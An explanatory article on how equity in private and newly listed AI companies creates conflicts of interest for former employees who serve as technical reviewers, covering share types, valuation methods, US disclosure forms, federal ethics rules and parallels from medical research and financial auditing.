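# Equity in private AI companies as a conflict of interest for technical reviewers

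## What former employees of AI labs hold, and why it matters when they review the lab

A technical reviewer is a specialist who judges an AI company's models, research or safety practices for a board, an auditor or a government body. Few people can do this well for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and many of those who can learned how at a company that builds them. These companies pay their staff partly in equity. So when a board looks for someone who understands how a lab tests its models and where the tests tend to fail, it will often find a candidate who gains or loses money depending on what she concludes.

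The sums can be very large. In the final prospectus for its November 2026 share sale, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed about 1.77 billion shares under outstanding options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units. At the offer price, these are worth $232.5 billion, or about $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). That average overstates what a typical employee would receive because it ignores taxes and the price that option holders must pay for their shares. It also divides the whole pool among current staff, although former employees presumably hold some of it. But even a hundredth of the average would be more than $400,000, a large financial stake for someone reviewing the company.

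### Shares, options and stock units

A stake is any holding whose value depends on the company's share price. An employee's grant usually vests only once they have met its conditions, most often by staying for a set time. Leaving the company does not by itself forfeit vested equity, though some contracts have let companies cancel it. Many US technology companies spread vesting over four years, with nothing vesting in the first months.

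Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over fears about AI safety, after four months there. He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that staff must stay six months for their stock to vest, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. But he still has equity in his previous employer, OpenAI, a leading competitor of Anthropic. If he reviewed Anthropic, that equity would be a different conflict of interest from owning Anthropic stock, and not obviously a smaller one.

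A former employee with vested shares owns part of the company, and she gains or loses a dollar per share for every dollar the price moves. If the company is private, she usually cannot sell when she likes, because transfers tend to need the company's consent.

A stock option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, the exercise price, before a set date. On paper, it is worth the share price minus the exercise price. If the share price falls below the exercise price, the option is not worth using, but the holder owes nothing. Leaving the company often brings the deadline forward. Many US companies give leavers about 90 days to exercise vested options, while others allow years, so it is worth checking whether someone who left a year ago still has theirs. Exercising options takes cash and can trigger tax on shares the holder cannot yet sell. Employees' options and stock units create more tax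 and cash-flow problems the later a company lists, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 noted in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备* (2026), a report on OpenAI's purchase of about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff.

A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a company's promise to give an employee a share once certain conditions are met. At listed companies, the usual condition is working there for a set time. Private companies often also require that the company be listed or sold, partly so that staff don't owe income tax on shares that have no market. Former employees who worked long enough keep their RSUs, but they receive nothing unless the company is listed or sold, and many grants expire if that takes too many years.

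From 2019, OpenAI's business arm was a "capped-profit" company under a nonprofit, and it gave staff profit participation units (PPUs) instead of ordinary stock. These were rights to a portion of future profits, up to a limit. Employees could sell them in sales that the company arranged, at prices tied to its valuation, so in practice they worked much like shares. In October 2025, a recapitalisation replaced the units with ordinary stock, as Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, announced in *Built to benefit everyone*. Current and former employees and investors together then held 47% of the company, the nonprofit 26% and Microsoft around 27%, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Completes Split into Two Entities*. Someone who left OpenAI before the change may still describe her holding as PPUs, so whoever records her answer should note what the units have become.

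### What a conflict of interest is

A conflict of interest is a set of circumstances in which a secondary interest, such as money, might unduly influence someone's professional judgement about a primary one. The US Institute of Medicine gave a similar definition for doctors and medical researchers in 2009. For a technical reviewer, the primary interest is getting the assessment right.

A former employee who holds shares in the lab she reviews has a conflict of interest before she assesses anything, even if she then gets everything right. Saying so does not accuse her of bias, and a good reputation does not remove the conflict. Arguments about particular reviewers tend to become arguments about character, which are mostly a waste of time because whoever appoints a reviewer can find out how many shares she holds but cannot see her motives. AI companies sometimes treat the lack of a financial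 stake as a qualification. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which generally has the power to elect a majority of its directors, as a body of "financially disinterested trustees".

Equity is not the only reason a former employee may go easy on a lab. She may also have friends there or believe in its mission, and these loyalties might well matter more than money, so having no shares does not make a reviewer neutral. It still makes sense to start with equity, because an outsider can measure it and the reviewer can often get rid of it, neither of which is true of friendship.

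Reviewers can also have less direct financial ties to the companies they assess. In September 2026, the United Nations acknowledged conflicts of interest on its expert panel on AI after Ahmed investigated the panel's close links to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed (*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, 2026). Equity is a more direct tie because the reviewer's own wealth rises and falls with the company's value.

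A body that finds a conflict has several possible responses:

- Disclosure puts the stake on record, so that others can take it into account, and leaves it in place.
- Divestiture means getting rid of the stake by sale, gift or surrender, so that its owner no longer gains or loses with the company.
- A blind trust hands the reviewer's assets to an independent trustee, who manages and sells them without telling her what the trust holds.
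- Recusal means that she takes no part in the matter, and a limited role is a softer version in which she might answer technical questions but not vote.
- A waiver is a written decision that she may take part despite the conflict.
- The body can also appoint someone else, which is easy where experts are plentiful and costly where they are scarce.

### Which AI companies are private and which are listed

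Several of these responses are easier when the shares trade on an exchange, and in 2026 that changed for two of the leading labs. The details below are current as of 6 December 2026.

OpenAI is still private. It had expected to go public in 2026 and now expects to do so in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. But insiders still have billions of shares under lock-ups, which are agreements not to sell for a set period after a listing.

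xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now part of a listed company too. It had merged with SpaceX, his rocket company, not long before SpaceX went public, as Ruwitch (2026) noted in *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*. SpaceX made its Nasdaq debut on 12 June 2026, by the account in The Straits Times' *SpaceX value surges past $2 trillion in historic IPO debut* (2026). Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose shares have traded since 2004. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which also develop large models, went public in 1986, 1997 and 2012.

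It is harder to tell what a reviewer has a stake in when a lab has a publicly traded parent company. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%, according to Bloomberg figures that Dina cited. A former DeepMind researcher with Alphabet stock therefore has an indirect interest in Anthropic, though it is probably small relative to her holding and she may never have thought of it. A parent company's share price also depends less on any one AI model if the company has other large businesses. SpaceX's share price depends on rockets and satellites as well as on xAI's models, so a review of those models should affect $1 million of SpaceX stock less than it would affect $1 million of stock in a company that only makes the models.

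### An example reviewer

A hypothetical reviewer left a private lab 14 months ago, and a government panel now wants her to help assess the lab's next model. She holds 10,000 vested shares, which she bought for $5 each and the company last priced at $100 each. She also has 4,000 vested options with an exercise price of $20, which her contract lets her keep, and 3,000 RSUs. She has met the RSUs' service requirement, but they pay out only if the company goes public or someone buys it.

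| Holding | Value at $100 a share | Value at $90 a share |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 shares | $1,000,000 | $900,000 |
| 4,000 options (share price minus $20) | $320,000 | $280,000 |
| 3,000 RSUs, if they pay out | $300,000 | $270,000 |
| Total | $1,620,000 | $1,450,000 |

Her stake is worth $1.62 million on paper. A 10% fall in the share price would cost her $170,000, because each of her 17,000 shares, options and units would lose $10.

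It also helps to count units, because an option's current value can understate how much its holder's wealth depends on the share price. Suppose her 4,000 options had an exercise price of $95 instead of $20. They would be worth only $20,000 today, and a reader of her disclosure form might dismiss them as too small to matter. But if the share price doubled to $200, they would be worth $420,000, a gain of $400,000, which is the same gain the $20 options would make.

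She would keep less than $1.62 million, because the figures are before tax. The table has already subtracted the $80,000 it would cost her to exercise the options. If she sold her shares at $100, she would have a gain of $950,000 to declare. The wealth adviser Aspiriant points out in *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026) that options, RSUs and shares can each raise different tax questions. The $100 price is also uncertain, because a private company's share price comes from its last funding round or company-arranged share sale, which may be many months old. The $300,000 for the RSUs assumes that the company will be listed or sold. If that never happens, her stake is worth $1.32 million.

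### How a review could move the price

Suppose the panel finds that the new model helps users with dangerous requests more often than the company had reported. The company postpones the release by four months to fix the problem. Revenue arrives later than planned, some customers sign with a competitor, and investors in the next funding round offer $90 a share instead of the $100 they would have offered, which accounts for the $170,000.

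A finding could also delay a listing, which would hurt her even if the share price stayed at $100. If she would accept 10% less to have money a year sooner, a one-year delay makes her RSUs worth $30,000 less to her. If the RSUs lapse before the listing, she loses all $300,000, considerably more than she would lose from the 10% fall.

There is some evidence that worries about safety can hold up a listing. In the week of Coxon's resignation Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that given everything happening with safety it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and he all but ruled out 2026, as Garfinkle (2026) recounted in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. Taken at face value, this means that Coxon's warning helped to postpone the listing of a company in which he himself holds equity. (It also suggests that people do sometimes act against their stake.)

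The episode is weak evidence, though, partly because a resignation post with more than 115 million views is not a typical technical review. Garfinkle also wondered whether apocalyptic fears are easier to talk about than present concerns. OpenAI has since had more ordinary trouble. EconoTimes reported that the company cut the target valuation for its current fundraising from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion after investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

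Most single reviews would probably move the price very little. Many confirm what investors already believe or find faults that the company can fix before release, and some never become public. A reviewer on a panel of seven has only one vote. Prices also move a great deal for other reasons. Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026), and at $88.30 on their second, by the figures in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). That one-day fall of about 9% is nearly as large as the one in the example. Newly listed shares are volatile, but changes of this size also happen at private companies, as when OpenAI cut its target by about 11%.

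How much the example reviewer's stake matters therefore depends heavily on what the panel asks her to decide. If a harsh finding has one chance in fifty of causing a 10% fall, it costs her $3,400 on average, perhaps a few days' consulting fees. That is unlikely to sway many people whose professional standing depends on being right. If the panel decides whether the lab may release its most important model, and a harsh finding has an even chance of causing the same fall, the average cost is $85,000, not counting any loss on her RSUs through a later listing.

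## Finding out what a reviewer holds, and what disclosure achieves

A panel can only do this kind of arithmetic if it knows what the reviewer holds, and she may not know herself. Someone who left a lab 14 months ago probably remembers the size of her first grant, but she is less likely to remember how many options lapsed when she left, or to have noticed that the company has since split its shares. So whoever runs the intake should work from documents and finish before the panel announces her name or shows her anything confidential.

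### What to ask for

The intake can go in this order:

1. The reviewer lists every AI company that she or anyone in her household has worked for, advised or invested in.
2. She supplies the documents below for each company on the list.
3. A staff member asks her about the kinds of holding that people tend to forget.
4. The staff member counts the units, values them and writes down which price they used.
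5. She signs the result and agrees to report any change, such as a sale or a job offer, within perhaps 30 days.

A former employee can usually download most of the documents from the website where the company manages its equity:

- Grant agreements give the number of shares, options or units, the vesting schedule, and the exercise price and expiry date of any options.
- The equity plan contains the rules common to all grants, including what happens to them when someone leaves or when the company changes hands.
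- Exercise records show which options she has turned into shares, and when.
- A separation agreement can extend or shorten the deadline for exercising options. It may also let the company cancel equity or restrict what she says about it.
- Records of past tender offers, in which a company lets holders sell a limited number of shares at a set price, show what she sold and whether she could have sold more.
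- A dated statement of current holdings is a check on all of these.

If the reviewer has promised to keep any of these documents confidential, she may need the company's permission to share them. Asking could reveal to the company who is about to review it, so the panel has to decide whether that is acceptable.

### Holdings that people forget

Most people asked "do you own stock in this company?" will think of their own shares. On the public US disclosure form, officials must also report the assets of their spouse and dependent children, according to the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) guide. RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* also covers domestic partners and anyone else in the household. The wider version seems better for AI, where a reviewer may well live with someone who works at another lab and may not be married to them.

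A reviewer may also hold equity in a competitor, as Coxon does in OpenAI, and a panel that asked only about the lab under review would not find out.

Some people own part of a lab through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists to hold one investment, so their names don't appear among the lab's shareholders. OpenAI warns about SPVs, digital tokens that represent its equity, and "forward" contracts, which typically promise shares or their value at a later date. It says unauthorised deals of this kind violate its transfer restrictions and may invalidate the underlying equity. This gives a reviewer who has bought or sold such an interest a reason not to mention it, so the staff member should ask about each kind by name.

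Ordinary funds can hold shares in AI companies too. The panel can ask a reviewer to name any technology or venture funds she holds, and to say only that she has broad index funds if she does. Index funds would take a long time to go through, and they usually put only a small part of their money into any one lab.

Loans make a stake riskier. Some employees borrow from the company or a specialist lender to exercise their options. If the example reviewer owed $400,000 against her $1 million of shares, a 10% fall in the share price would cut the value of her stake, net of the loan, from $600,000 to $500,000, a loss of one sixth. Some lenders instead take a share of any gain, which would make her stake smaller than it looks.

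A promise to give shares to charity reduces a reviewer's stake only if it is binding. Beth Barnes, who worked at OpenAI before she founded the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, made a legally binding pledge in September 2021 to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity. A reviewer with such a pledge keeps 20 cents of each dollar the stake gains. A reviewer who only intends to donate can still change her mind, so the panel should count her whole stake. The panel should also ask whether the reviewer has already made the gift. OpenAI told current and former staff in November 2025 that they could donate eligible shares (Field 2025, *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*), so some earlier promises may since have become completed gifts.

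### Valuing shares that have no market price

The panel can value shares in a listed company by multiplying the number of shares by the latest closing price. For a private company, the panel usually has three prices to choose from, and they can differ widely.

The lowest valuation is normally the "409A", named after a section of the US tax code. Employees can face extra tax if a company grants them options with an exercise price below the fair value of its stock, so private companies pay an appraiser to estimate that value, usually at least once a year. The appraiser values the common stock that employees get, whereas investors mostly buy preferred stock, which often entitles them to get their money back first if the company sells for a low price. Appraisers also tend to discount the stock because holders can't easily sell it. These are sensible reasons for a lower valuation, but the company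 also benefits from one because it can offer new staff a lower exercise price.

The price in the last tender offer is what buyers paid for employees' stock and, if recent, is often the best single figure for its value. But the company decides who may take part and how much they may sell, so the price may differ from what an open market would produce.

Newspapers calculate a company's valuation by multiplying its number of shares by the share price in the last funding round. That price can overstate what a former employee's common stock is worth, because investors in the round usually buy preferred stock. The gap tends to narrow as a listing approaches, since preferred stock usually converts into common stock when the company lists.

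Suppose that the example reviewer's $100 came from the last funding round, the last tender offer was at $85 and the 409A valuation is $60:

| Price used | 10,000 shares | 4,000 options | 3,000 RSUs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding round, $100 | $1,000,000 | $320,000 | $300,000 | $1,620,000 |
| Tender offer, $85 | $850,000 | $260,000 | $255,000 | $1,365,000 |
| 409A valuation, $60 | $600,000 | $160,000 | $180,000 | $940,000 |

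She could honestly report $940,000 or $1.62 million. The panel should probably use the highest price from the past year, because understating a conflict seems worse than overstating it, and should record the other two prices as well. It should also record the number of units, 17,000, because that doesn't depend on the choice of price, and because her options would look worthless at both the tender price and the 409A valuation if their exercise price were $95.

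Unit counts can also go out of date. Anthropic sold shares at $589.01 each in May 2026, in a round that valued it at $965 billion, according to Forge's *Anthropic stock*. The figures in SmartAsset's *Anthropic IPO* imply a value of about $1.5 trillion at the November offer price of $83. The share price fell by 86% while the company's value rose by more than half, so there were about 11 times as many shares, presumably because of a share split. Anyone who multiplied the unit count on an old grant agreement by the new price would understate the stake roughly tenfold.

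### The US disclosure forms

The US government uses two main financial disclosure forms. Senior officials file OGE Form 278e, which the public can read. Less senior staff whose work could affect private interests file OGE Form 450, which is confidential. Most special government employees, who serve no more than 130 days in a year, also file Form 450. Part-time expert advisers usually have this status, so a reviewer on a government panel would probably file the confidential form.

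On Form 278e, filers report each asset's value in a bracket. The lowest reportable bracket is $1,001 to $15,000, and the next ones end at $50,000, $100,000, $250,000, $500,000, $1 million, $5 million, $25 million and $50 million. The top bracket covers anything over $50 million. If an asset belongs only to the filer's spouse or dependent child, the filer can report it as "over $1,000,000", so a spouse's $2 million of lab stock can look the same as $200 million.

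These brackets hide much of the disagreement about price. At $100 a share, the example reviewer would put her shares between $500,001 and $1 million, and her options and RSUs each between $250,001 and $500,000. She would tick the same three boxes at $85, but at $60 her options and RSUs would each drop one bracket.

Private stock causes more trouble because filers can choose how to value it. Under the federal regulation, which CustomsMobile reprints, they can make a good faith estimate if finding the exact value would be too hard or expensive. If the stock has no public market, they can also use its year-end book value, which is the company's assets minus its debts as recorded in its accounts. An AI lab's book value may be a small fraction of what investors pay for it. If the example lab had net assets of $10 a share, its former employee could report $100,000 for shares that investors would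 value at $1 million.

Filers who can't make a good faith estimate may write that the value is "not readily ascertainable". For carried interest, a share of an investment fund's profits, OGE tells filers to mark a value bracket, or to leave the value blank and write this phrase if they can't ascertain it, and in either case to explain how the fund calculates their share. Some filers treat stock options in a similar way and give the number, exercise price and expiry date, so a reader can work out the exposure. The phrase alone doesn't let a reader do that, and a review board should rarely accept it for stock in a leading lab, which will usually have had a funding round or tender offer in the past year or two.

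Form 450 gives less information about the size of a holding. Filers name their assets but don't have to value them, so $2,000 and $20 million of stock in the same lab produce the same entry. An agency that relies on the form will learn that there is a conflict but will have to ask how large it is.

### What a review board should publish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that a lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the company under audit and that everyone else on the audit should disclose what they hold. It also suggests public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. The paper has co-authors at METR, Apollo Research and many other organisations, but co-authorship doesn't commit their employers. ISED, the Canadian government's innovation department, proposes a looser standard in *What information should AI evaluators share?*,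 under which evaluators should at minimum signal any potential conflicts of interest.

Readers of the board's findings need to know which companies a reviewer has a stake in, whether she holds shares, options or RSUs, and roughly how much they are worth. The federal brackets are precise enough for reporting the value. The board should also publish the date of the valuation, the price it used and what it did about the conflict. If a reviewer holds nothing, the board should publish that too, because otherwise readers can't tell whether she has no stake or the board never asked.

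The board can keep the underlying documents private, along with exact unit counts, details of any loans and the names of family members. Publishing these would give readers little more to judge by, and it would put off some good reviewers, especially those with the largest holdings, who may reasonably worry about scams and begging letters.

### How well disclosure works

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. This is probably because it is cheap and nobody has to give anything up. There is some evidence that disclosure can make advice worse.

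In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had students guess how much money was in jars of coins. Each guesser saw the jars briefly and from a distance, and got advice from another student who had looked at them up close. The researchers paid some advisers more when the guess was accurate and others more when it was high. They told only some of the guessers whose advisers gained from high guesses about that incentive.

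Advisers who gained from accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average, and the average guess was about $14. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 when the guesser didn't know about the incentive, and the average guess was about $17. When the guesser did know, they suggested about $24, and the average guess was about $18. Disclosure therefore raised the advice by about $4. Guessers discounted the advice more when they knew about the incentive, but not enough to cancel out the increase, and on average they did worse with disclosure.

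The researchers suggested that the advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the guessers to discount their advice, or because they felt morally freer to exaggerate once the guessers had fair warning. Their follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), found support for both explanations. It also found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw unbiased advice next to it. This is a reason for a review board to have someone without a stake assess the same evidence separately.

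Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars, but with advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Experts on frontier models compete to some extent, since a board need not appoint them twice, but there are few of them and it may take years for anyone to discover that a review was too kind. I expect reputation to restrain them less than it restrains advisers whose clients soon find out whether the advice was accurate.

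Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these results won't carry over to real life, because disclosure works best in experiments that make the adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically obvious. A former employee who reviews her old lab will usually believe what she writes. Any effect of her stake will probably come through small choices, such as which tests to run or whether to treat a worrying result as a fluke. A board that knows about her shares can guess the direction of the bias, but it can't adjust a conclusion like "the safeguards are adequate" the way it could adjust a number.

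Model reviews also differ from the coin-jar experiments in a way that should make disclosure more useful. The guessers had little to go on besides the advice, while a board can ask for test logs or have someone else rerun the tests. The experiments are therefore a better guide to judgement calls, such as whether a lab's plan for a more capable model is good enough, than to results that another person can reproduce.

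Disclosure can also deter conflicts of interest before anyone gives advice. In experiments where advisers could turn down a conflict, having to disclose it led many of them to refuse it. Reviewers with equity may respond similarly. Barnes sold all her OpenAI stock to minimise any real or perceived conflict with METR's work, and a reviewer who knows her holdings will appear in a public register has one more reason to sell if she can.

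### What AI evaluators publish about their own stakes

Organisations that evaluate AI models tend to publish more about their funding than about what their staff own. METR promises to mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and, in its reports on companies, to disclose any that remain. It doesn't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, and it acknowledges that labs give it free use of their models.

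METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) includes a detailed account of the review process. METR explained that it had signed a nondisclosure agreement, that Anthropic could have vetoed publication and that Anthropic made no redactions. The account doesn't cover whether the reviewers held Anthropic stock. A reader who knows about METR's promise might infer that there was no unresolved conflict.

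The nonprofit FAR.AI, which also tests models for developers, caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its total. It describes this and other safeguards in *We are committed to transparency*, which has no rule on equity held by staff.

AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, was co-founded by Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage lists several non-executive employees and former employees of frontier AI companies among the funders, and says that no donor provides a majority of the money. The post doesn't mention equity held by AVERI's own staff. The omission matters less than it would for METR, because AVERI doesn't mainly intend to carry out audits itself, but its staff do plan to run pilot audits with companies. Each audit report could fill the gap with one sentence stating what the people who worked on it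 hold in the company, or that they hold nothing.

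## Deciding whether the stake rules the reviewer out

Whether a reviewer's stake rules her out depends mostly on who appoints her. If a US federal agency appoints her, a criminal statute applies. If a lab hires her for an outside audit, or a nonprofit wants her on its review board, that statute does not apply, and the organization has to rely on state law, a contract or its own policy. The federal test is still the best place to start, because regulators have worked out its details over decades and any other body can copy it.

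### The federal conflict-of-interest statute

Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code forbids executive branch employees to work on certain government business that affects their own finances. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years if the violation was wilful. The statute, *§ 208. Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, expressly includes special government employees, so it covers an adviser who works ten days a year, even without pay. It doesn't cover committee members whom an agency appoints as "representatives" of an industry or another outside group, since they are not government employees. A technical reviewer is there to give her own judgement, which is the job of a special government employee, so an agency shouldn't call her a representative just because it wants her expertise.

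The statute applies only if she participates "personally and substantially". Personally means doing the work herself or directly supervising someone who does. She doesn't need a vote, because the statute also covers recommendations, advice and investigation. Under the regulations, her participation is substantial if it is significant to the matter, even if it doesn't settle the outcome. A single contribution at a critical step can be enough. For example, a reviewer participates substantially if she designs the panel's tests for dangerous capabilities, but not if she only arranges its meetings.

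The work must also concern a "particular matter", one that focuses on specific people or companies, or on a discrete and identifiable class of them. A review of one lab's model is clearly a particular matter. Rules for a single industry usually are too; the regulations' example is safety standards for trucks on interstate highways. Broad policy that affects a large and diverse group is not, so a reviewer with lab shares could probably advise the government on how schools should teach children about AI.

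A reviewer violates section 208 only if she knows about the financial interest, though she needn't know that the law forbids her to act on it. If her husband bought into a special purpose vehicle that holds shares in a lab and never told her, she does not violate the section by reviewing that lab. A careful intake will often uncover such a holding, and she then has the knowledge the section requires.

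Finally, the matter must have a direct and predictable effect on the interest. The ethics office's explanation of the law, *18 U.S.C. § 208*, says a direct effect requires a "close causal link" between the matter and the effect. An effect isn't direct if it depends on speculative or unrelated events. It is predictable if there is a real possibility that it will happen. The amount of money is irrelevant, so section 208 treats an average cost to the example reviewer of $3,400 the same as one of $85,000. The odds used to calculate those averages could still matter, because an ethics official might regard a one-in-fifty chance of a price fall as speculative.

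This is probably the hardest part of the test to apply to AI, because many government reviews of models have no legal consequences. The link to the share price is close if a panel can delay a release, but if it only publishes a technical assessment, the price falls only if customers or investors read it and react. That seems less direct, but a government finding that a model helps people make weapons could easily drive away some of a lab's customers without any further agency decision. An agency that is unsure should probably assume that the statute applies, since the reviewer is the one who could be prosecuted if the agency is wrong. She should get the ethics official's advice in writing. It doesn't bind prosecutors, but they are much less likely to charge someone who followed it.

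### Whose interests count

The statute treats the financial interests of some other people and organisations as the reviewer's own. It covers her spouse, minor children and general business partners, and any organisation where she is an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee. It also covers anyone with whom she is negotiating or has already arranged a job.

A reviewer with no shares can still have a disqualifying interest. Suppose she works for a company that tests models for the lab under review and hopes to renew the contract. Her employer's interest in the renewal counts as hers if the review is likely to affect the renewal. The same applies if she is discussing a job with the lab, which may be common because labs hire many of the people who are good at evaluating them.

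Equity held by an unmarried partner or an adult child does not count under section 208, however large the stake. An impartiality rule for federal employees, 5 CFR 2635.502, partly fills this gap. It applies when a matter involves specific parties and is likely to affect the finances of someone in the reviewer's household. If a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality, she should stay out unless the agency authorises her to take part.

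### Small holdings of listed stock

Congress let the Office of Government Ethics exempt interests that are too remote or too small to matter. Under 5 CFR 2640.202, an official can work on a matter despite owning some stock in the companies it affects. The limits apply to the combined holdings of the official, her spouse and her minor children:

- If the companies are parties to the matter, the household can hold up to $15,000 of their stock in total.
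- If the matter involves specific parties and the household's stock is in other companies that it affects, such as competitors, the limit is $25,000.
- For rules and other matters of general applicability, the household can hold up to $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 in all of them.

The office raised the limit for parties from $5,000 to $15,000 in 2002 (Federal Register, 2002). The limits then stayed the same for many years, but an agency should check the current regulation before relying on them. Separate exemptions cover holdings of any size in diversified mutual funds and holdings of up to $50,000 in funds that concentrate on one sector.

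The exemptions for stock cover only publicly traded shares, so a single share in a private company can disqualify a reviewer, even though $14,000 of listed stock does not.

There are some good reasons for this. Applying a dollar limit requires a price, and private shares may have several. In the example, 200 shares would be worth $20,000 at the funding-round price, $17,000 at the tender price and $12,000 under the 409A valuation, so whether they fell under a $15,000 limit would depend on which price the official chose. Government decisions can also determine whether a small private company succeeds or fails, but they rarely have much effect on a large listed one. Finally, listed stock is easier to sell, so someone who holds too much can usually sell the excess the same day.

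The argument about size doesn't work for OpenAI, which is private but has sought a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A small holding there is no more of a conflict than an equally small one in Anthropic, and the rule treats them differently mainly because that is easier to administer. A review board outside government could reasonably apply one limit to both, provided it values private shares at the highest recent price.

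Anthropic's listing made its stock eligible for the exemption. Someone who owns 180 shares, worth $14,940 at the offer price of $83, can now use it if her household owns no other shares. This will help people who bought a few shares through a broker more than it helps former employees, most of whom probably hold far more than $15,000.

### Recent employers and leaving payments

A reviewer who sells every share may still be ruled out, because the impartiality rule also covers recent employers. For a year after leaving a company, she has a "covered relationship" with it. If the company is a party to a matter, the agency must consider whether a reasonable person would doubt her impartiality in it. The agency can still authorise her to take part if the government's need for her outweighs that doubt.

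The example reviewer left 14 months ago, so this one-year period ended two months ago. But the rule also covers people and companies with whom an official has a contractual or financial relationship. The reviewer holds her RSUs and options under contracts with her old lab, so an ethics official could reasonably conclude that the covered relationship will last as long as those contracts do.

A stricter rule, 5 CFR 2635.503, applies to "extraordinary payments" from a former employer. A payment is extraordinary if it is worth more than $10,000, in cash or equity, the employer decided to make it after learning that the person might take a government job, and it was not part of the employer's established pay or benefits. For two years after receiving the payment, the official must stay out of any particular matter in which that employer is a party, unless the agency waives the rule.

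Suppose a lab hears that its safety researcher is joining a government panel and lets $50,000 of her unvested stock vest early as a thank-you. If the lab has no plan or history of doing this for other departing employees, she can't review its models for two years, and selling the stock does not shorten the period. This rule on extraordinary payments is aimed at favours to future officials, so it doesn't cover stock that vested on its normal schedule, even if that stock was worth millions. The panel's intake should therefore include the date and reason for any special vesting, bonus or extension of an option deadline.

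### Why medical research became stricter about private equity

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he died on 17 September 1999, four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him an experimental gene therapy. He had a mild form of a rare liver disorder, which he controlled with diet and medicine. The researchers were testing the therapy's safety, and he didn't expect it to cure him.

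James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, had founded a private company called Genovo. The company paid for part of the institute's research and had rights to commercialise the results. Wilson and the university both owned equity in Genovo. When another biotechnology company bought it in 2000, Wilson reportedly received stock worth $13.5 million, and the university $1.4 million.

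A university committee had reviewed the conflict and limited Wilson's role in the trial, and the consent form included a sentence about the financial interests of Wilson, Genovo and the university. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later found that the researchers had treated Gelsinger although his ammonia level was higher than the trial's rules allowed, and had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier patients. Nobody has shown that equity in Genovo caused any of these failures, and Wilson denied that money had influenced the work, but nobody could rule it out. The disclosure in the consent form did little to reassure the public after Gelsinger, a teenager, died.

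Professional bodies reacted quickly. In 2000 the American Society of Gene Therapy adopted a policy that researchers who choose patients, obtain their consent or manage their care must not hold equity in a company sponsoring the trial. The federal government moved more slowly. Its 1995 rules for research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, exempted equity worth up to $10,000 if it was no more than 5% of a company. A 2011 revision lowered the limit for listed companies to $5,000, including recent payments from the company, and removed the exemption for private companies. Under 42 CFR 50.603, "any equity interest" in a private company is now a significant financial interest if it reasonably appears to relate to the researcher's work.

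The researcher reports a "significant" interest, which isn't forbidden in itself. The university then decides whether the interest could directly and significantly affect the design, conduct or reporting of the research. If so, the university has to manage the conflict, perhaps by having someone else analyse the data.

The FDA also has a rule for people who run clinical trials, 21 CFR part 54. A company that applies to sell a drug must disclose an investigator's equity in the trial's sponsor if the sponsor is private, or if it is listed and the equity is worth more than $50,000. The FDA can then audit the data, ask for another study or decline to rely on the results. The rule dates from 1998, so officials were already worried about equity in private companies the year before Gelsinger died.

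Financial auditing has the strictest rule. Under Rule 2-01 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) Regulation S-X, an accountant is not independent if the firm, anyone on the audit team or a member of their immediate family has "any direct investment in an audit client". This includes a single share, whether the client is listed or private. The rule also bars former employees of the client from taking part in the audit of any period when they worked there. Selling shares does not remove this second conflict, since a person may not want to find fault with her own earlier work. If the example reviewer built some of her old lab's safety tests, she should not decide whether they were good enough.

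| Rule | Listed stock that triggers it | Private stock that triggers it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 208, where the company is a party | Over $15,000 | Any | No participation without a waiver |
| Health research funding | Over $5,000, including recent payments | Any | The university decides whether it must manage a conflict |
| FDA clinical trials | Over $50,000 | Any | The drug company discloses it and the FDA decides what to do |
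| SEC auditor independence | Any | Any | The auditor is not independent |

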